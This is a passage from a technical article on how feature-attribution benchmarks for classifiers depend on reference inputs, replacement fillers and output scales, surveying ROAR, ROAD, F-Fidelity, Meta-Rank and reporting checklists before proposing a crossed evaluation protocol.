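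The study shows that manipulation is possible with settings that reviewers would accept, but it does not examine whether anyone has manipulated a published comparison. One could look for evidence by rerunning published comparisons under the settings of rival papers and counting how often each paper's own method no longer ranks first. Even a high count would not prove intent, because researchers can favor their own method without meaning to. A researcher who believes that black is the right stand-in for a missing pixel will naturally use it in both the method and the test. Another who tries several settings while developing a method may keep the one that works best without comparing it fairly with the alternatives.

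## How a benchmark can fix the two choices

If a benchmark's organisers publish its settings before anyone runs a method, researchers can no longer search for settings that favour their own work. The organisers then need a reason to pick one replacement rule and one output scale over the others.

### One question for every method and the test

A precise question can give the organisers of a benchmark a reason to choose a particular reference input and output scale. Suppose they ask which words raise a classifier's probability for "positive" above the probability it gives when every word is a mask token. This question sets the reference input to a text of mask tokens and the attributed quantity to the probability of "positive", measured as a probability. Every method uses these settings, and the test replaces words with mask tokens and measures the same probability. Nguyen states a similar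 rule for language models, that a test must change the features that can receive credit and measure the quantity that the attribution explains.

Fixing both choices removes the disagreement in the linear model f = 3a + 2b. Once the organisers choose (3, 3) as the reference, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out all rank b first, and that ranking also scores better on a test that replaces inputs with 3. In a nonlinear model the methods can still disagree, but not because they use different references or scales.

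Some methods, such as attention weights and the plain gradient, cannot adopt a benchmark's reference input because they don't use one. An organiser can multiply the gradient by the difference between the input and the reference. For a linear model, this gives the Shapley values. Attention has no equally natural conversion.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that a test's filler should match the reference that gives an attribution its meaning. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, partly because only Integrated Gradients compares the image with a reference. Their test keeps the top-ranked pixels in one run and removes them in another. Each time, it retrains only the classifier's last layer on the altered images. The score is the gap in accuracy between the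 two runs over all removal levels, and higher is better:

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | not tested |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
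| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

Cai and colleagues treat the wins of Integrated Gradients on the three small datasets as evidence for their test, because theory predicted them. This is partly circular, since the test uses the same filler as Integrated Gradients, while the other two methods do not. But Integrated Gradients did not win on the Swin transformer, so a shared filler does not guarantee a win. Cai and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that contributions cancel along the path. For example, the model (a − b)² outputs zero everywhere on the straight line from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients therefore gives both features zero, although removing either one would raise the output to 1.

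Methods that use the benchmark's reference input have an advantage. This is fair if the benchmark's question comes from a real purpose, because using another reference answers a different question. But if the organisers chose the reference for convenience, ranking first shows only that a method suits their settings.

### Retraining on the altered inputs

Even when the question is clear, the altered inputs are still unfamiliar to the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes to fix this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall sharply.

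Their evidence that ordinary removal tests need correcting is strong. A ResNet50 classifies 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53 percent. Most of the fall therefore happened because the pictures were unlike those the original network was trained on, not because information was lost.

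ROAR measures accuracy, which depends only on which class scores highest, so the test gives the same result for logits, probabilities and log-odds. The test therefore needs no choice of output scale, but it misses every change that leaves the top class in place. The attributions still depend on the choice of scale and reference. Hooker and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with a black reference, while the test replaced removed pixels with the average colour. The retrained networks learned to ignore this filler, but retraining did not change the low scores that a black reference gives to dark pixels.

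This approach takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 methods and variants on three image collections, Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total.

A more basic problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose two features always have the same value and a network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first feature all the credit. If the test removes that feature, the original network fails, but a retrained network can use the second feature instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR then gives the correct attribution a bad score.

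An uninformative attribution can also get a good score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with an example of two coin flips, where the label is the result of the first. A map that always highlights the first coin gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing that coin leaves nothing that predicts the label. But the map is the same for every model, so it can't show which coin a particular model uses.

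They found a similar effect in photographs. Blurring an attribution map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though the blur uses only the map and so cannot add information about the model. The shape of the removed region also matters. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 61.95 percent accuracy when a random 90 percent of the pixels were removed, but only 5.33 percent when a random rectangle of the same size was removed. Both are random controls, so whether a method "beats random" can depend on which one the benchmark uses.

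This casts some doubt on ROAR's best-known result. Hooker and colleagues found that the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random pixels, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average over noisy copies of the image, did much better. They also noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed scattered pixels. Part of the gap may therefore come from the shape of the maps.

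Cai and colleagues give another reason for the poor results. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with the most negative scores stay in the image longest. These pixels can be highly informative. For example, a picture of a car may contain wheels that count as evidence for "truck", and a retrained network can use them to recognize cars.

The choice of output to attribute affects which pixels ROAR removes. If a feature adds 1 to the target's logit and 2 to every other class's logit, its score is positive for the raw logit but negative for the probability. ROAR would therefore remove it early when using logit scores and late when using probability scores. Cai and colleagues avoid this by ranking pixels by absolute score, or by keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels, and found that this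 separated the methods much less clearly.

### Cheaper ways to make removal less strange

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that a retrained network can infer the label from the shape of the removed region. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test greys out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The retrained network only has to find the grey patch, and its high accuracy makes the attribution look bad.

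Their alternative, ROAD, fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed region harder to spot. They report that retraining then hardly changes the results, so skipping it can reduce computation by up to 99 percent. Without retraining, the organisers test the same network that the maps explain. But ROAD's filler is still one replacement rule among many. Blurring the maps also improved ROAD scores in 78 of the 81 comparisons that Song and colleagues ran.

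Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, train one additional model for all the methods. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs from which they have removed random elements, up to a share β of the whole. Because the removals are random, they carry no information about the label or about any attribution. In the test, a random part of the top-ranked elements disappears, but never more than the copy saw in fine-tuning. If an input has d elements and the attribution selects s of them, the share of the selection that the test removes is

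α = min(α₀, βd / s)

where α₀ is the share that the organisers would like to remove. With 1,000 pixels, a selection of 400, α₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the test removes a quarter of the selection, or 100 pixels, instead of 200.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took one attribution method and added increasing amounts of noise to its maps, so they knew the correct order of the versions. The table shows how well four tests recovered that order on a ResNet when they removed the most relevant pixels. The values are rank correlations, with signs changed so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse.

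| Images and attribution | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity does at least as well as the other tests in every row. In three rows, however, removing fewer pixels gives a perfect result without fine-tuning. All four tests recovered the order perfectly when they removed the least relevant pixels. The experiment shows that F-Fidelity can tell a method from noisier versions of itself, but not that it can fairly compare two methods with different references. The test also still runs a copy of the classifier instead of the original.

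Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the copy by changing fine-tuning so that the model people use can itself handle masked text. They leave half of each batch intact and randomly mask between 0 and 100 percent of the tokens in the other half. On 16 datasets, versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, lost no accuracy on ordinary text, though they needed about twice as many passes through the data. A statistical check for unfamiliar inputs consistently accepted the masked texts only after this training, with exceptions in a few datasets when every token was masked.

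This meets the requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that training must cover the interventions used in a test. The paper also requires an attribution to predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance.

A method whose settings match the benchmark's keeps its advantage even when the inputs are familiar to the model. Madsen and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens in steps and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall from masking random tokens. One of the datasets they used, bAbI-2, consists of questions about short invented stories. On the resulting score, 100 is the theoretical best for a method that ignores whether a token counts for or against the answer. Methods that make this distinction can score above 100 by pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

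| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Beam search on the test itself | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Leave-one-out and beam search both mask tokens, as the test does, so Madsen and colleagues expected such methods to do best. On bAbI-2, however, signed Integrated Gradients does as well as leave-one-out. On SST-2, dropping the signs worsens leave-one-out's result by more than 116 points, far more than the 66 points between it and Integrated Gradients. A benchmark should therefore also fix whether methods rank tokens by signed or absolute scores.

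This approach needs a model that can be fine-tuned. Madsen and colleagues tested it only on models that learn from masked text. They did not test models that predict the next token, which include most chatbots, and left those for future work.

### Averaging over settings

Organisers can use many settings and combine the results instead of choosing one. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this in the benchmark Meta-Rank, which compares eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of image collection and network. It tests each combination twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first, which makes 26 test cases.

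Rankings varied widely between cases. Duan and colleagues call a rank correlation above 0.8 strong. When only the network changed, 2 of 18 correlations were strong, and when only the image collection changed, 5 of 18 were. None of the nine correlations between the two removal orders was strong. However, rankings changed little during the later stages of a single network's training.

They also ran ROAD on two networks with both removal orders, four cases in all, and again found no strong correlation. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the two networks. But Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to make the two removal orders agree on the same network, and here they did not agree strongly either. Although there are only four cases, they show that ROAD's consistency does not extend to every network and dataset.

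To combine the 26 rankings, Meta-Rank counts how often each method beats each other method. If P is the share of cases in which method M beats method N, their scores κ should satisfy

κ(M) − κ(N) = log( P / (1 − P) )

If a method wins 20 of 26 cases against another, its score should be higher by log(20/6), or 1.20. If it wins all 26, the formula gives an infinite difference, so the organisers need some way to limit extreme values. Eight methods form 28 pairs, each giving one equation, and Meta-Rank solves these equations together for one score per method.

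Gradient × input comes first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. By the formula, a lead of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56 percent of cases, or between 14 and 15 of the 26. First place is uncertain because this lead is small and the 26 cases are not independent, since they come from only 13 networks. Deconvolution is much more clearly last, at −3.97 compared with −0.97 for the next-worst method.

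Meta-Rank varies the images, networks and removal order but not the rule for replacing removed pixels or the output scale. Duan and colleagues expect a wider range of test cases to cancel out the bias that replacement introduces. This could work if the bias favoured different methods in different cases, but if it favours the same methods throughout, adding cases will only make the estimate of their advantage more precise.

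Adding more fillers would not settle the matter either, because the result would depend on which fillers the organisers include. In the linear example, suppose the test uses the same filler t for both features. Removing a lowers the output by 12 − 3t, and removing b lowers it by 10 − 2t, so the ranking that puts a first wins when t is below 2. It wins two of three tests if the fillers are 0, 1 and 3, but only one if they are 0, 3 and 4.

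Averaging over settings makes sense when they are a sample of something users care about. For example, a developer who wants a method for many kinds of photograph can reasonably average over image collections. Averaging can also cancel noise, such as that from random draws of filler text. But if each filler defines a different comparison, the average combines answers to different questions with arbitrary weights.

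### Known answers

Planted rules, like the code words in Delaunay's audit, let a benchmark check attributions without removing features. The test needs no replacement rule or output scale because it only checks whether the planted feature ranks first. The attribution methods themselves still need both. For example, if all the reference notes contain the code word, its Shapley value is zero even though the rule depends on it.

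Madsen and colleagues also note that earlier studies with planted answers concluded that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. A method that succeeds on a planted rule may therefore not succeed on the model that people want to explain. Planted rules are better suited to exposing failures, because a method that misses an obvious code word under sensible settings has a problem users should know about.

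Researchers can also use known answers to test faithfulness scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edits reference circuits in small models to create variants of equal size, then checks whether a faithfulness score identifies the variant that behaves better on new inputs. On a task about choosing a later year, the score ranked the worse of two variants first 4.4 percent of the time when the replacement activations came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, the error rate was 53.4 percent, slightly worse than random guessing.

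On another task, the reference circuit always scored higher than its variants, but the score still put 4.5 percent of pairs of variants in the wrong order when activations were replaced with those from other prompts, 9.9 percent with averages and 18.2 percent with zeros. This is good evidence against using zeros in circuit tests. But the measure of behaviour on new inputs also involves replaced activations, so using activations from other prompts may do well partly because it resembles that measure.

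### What papers should report

Reporting the two choices takes very little effort, and readers need this information whichever remedy a benchmark uses. Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026. Under it, authors must state the output scale of the attribution, which may be a logit, a probability, a loss or something else. Other items cover the reference, the rule for absent features, the number of samples and the random seeds.

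The faithfulness item is much less specific. It requires authors to report at least one score, such as comprehensiveness or insertion, but not the test's replacement rule or output scale. A paper could complete all ten items without reporting either of these settings, both of which can reverse its ranking.

Their own examples have this gap. One uses Integrated Gradients with a blurred reference to explain the logit of an image classifier, and reports an insertion score of 0.74. It does not specify whether insertion started from a blurred or a plain canvas, or whether the score was based on the logit or the probability. The other uses TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows from the training data to explain a credit model, and states that the calculation has no sampling error. That is true for those 1,000 rows, but another sample of rows could give different scores, as Hwang and colleagues found.

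Sarpong and Commey also suggest how to investigate two methods that disagree. A researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their references and rules for absent features, and then measures each method's approximation error. The researcher should report a real disagreement between the methods only if all of these match. The same procedure would work for two tests that disagree, with the replacement rule and the test's output scale added to the checks.

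### A proposed crossed protocol

A benchmark can measure how much the settings matter by running every combination of them. The following protocol is a proposal, not an established standard. The small case has 100 film reviews of 40 tokens each, one classifier and three methods: leave-one-out, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients.

1. Before running anything, state the question and name the combination of settings that fits it best. The ranking under that combination is the main result.
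2. Compute every attribution with two references (mask tokens, and a text of tokens from other reviews) and on two scales (probability and log-odds).
3. Test every attribution with the same two fillers and on the same two scales. Draw new filler texts for the test, so that a method gains nothing from the quirks of one particular text.
4. Test 20 random rankings in the same way, ten that remove scattered tokens and ten that remove unbroken passages.
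5. Report how often the order of two methods reverses, and how much a method gains when its settings match the test's.

Changing the scale requires no extra runs. KernelSHAP and the tests can convert the outputs that they already have, and Integrated Gradients can multiply the gradient at each step by g′(p). The three methods on two scales with two references give 12 attributions per review. Leave-one-out ranks the tokens identically on both scales when there is a single filler text, so only 10 of the 12 rankings need testing. With five cut-offs for the number of tokens removed, the count is:

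| Step | Calculation | Runs per review |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 40 tokens × 2 references | 80 |
| KernelSHAP | 500 coalitions × 2 references | 1,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 steps × 2 references | 100 |
| Tests | 30 rankings × 5 cut-offs × 2 fillers | 300 |
| **Total** | | **1,481** |

For 100 reviews, this requires no training and 148,100 runs of the classifier, 10,000 of which also need a backward pass. The tests account for only a fifth of the runs, so a benchmark that already computes the attributions can add a second filler with little extra compute.

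Four choices with two options each make 16 combinations. To isolate one choice, such as the test's filler, the organisers compare the eight pairs of combinations that differ only in that choice. Three methods can be paired in three ways, so each choice gives 24 chances for two methods to reverse order. The organisers should report the share that reverse for each choice. They should also redraw the 100 reviews many times with replacement and count a reversal as clear only if each of the two opposite orders holds in at least 95 percent of the redraws. Otherwise, chance reversals between methods with nearly equal scores would make the settings look more important than they are.

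To measure the gain from matching, the organisers compare two versions of the same method on the same test. These comprehensiveness scores are invented:

| Method and reference | Test fills in masks | Test fills in other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A, masks | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| A, other tokens | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| B, masks | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| B, other tokens | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Method A scores higher when its reference matches the one used in the test, by 0.06 on the mask test (0.42 against 0.36) and by 0.04 on the other test (0.24 against 0.20). If A used masks and B used other tokens, A would lead on the mask test, 0.42 to 0.35, and B would lead on the other, 0.23 to 0.20. In the full table, A leads whenever both methods use the same reference, so the reversal comes from the references and not from the methods. But those leads are only 0.01 or 0.02, less than A gains from matching, and unless they persist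 when the organisers resample the reviews, the benchmark should report a tie.
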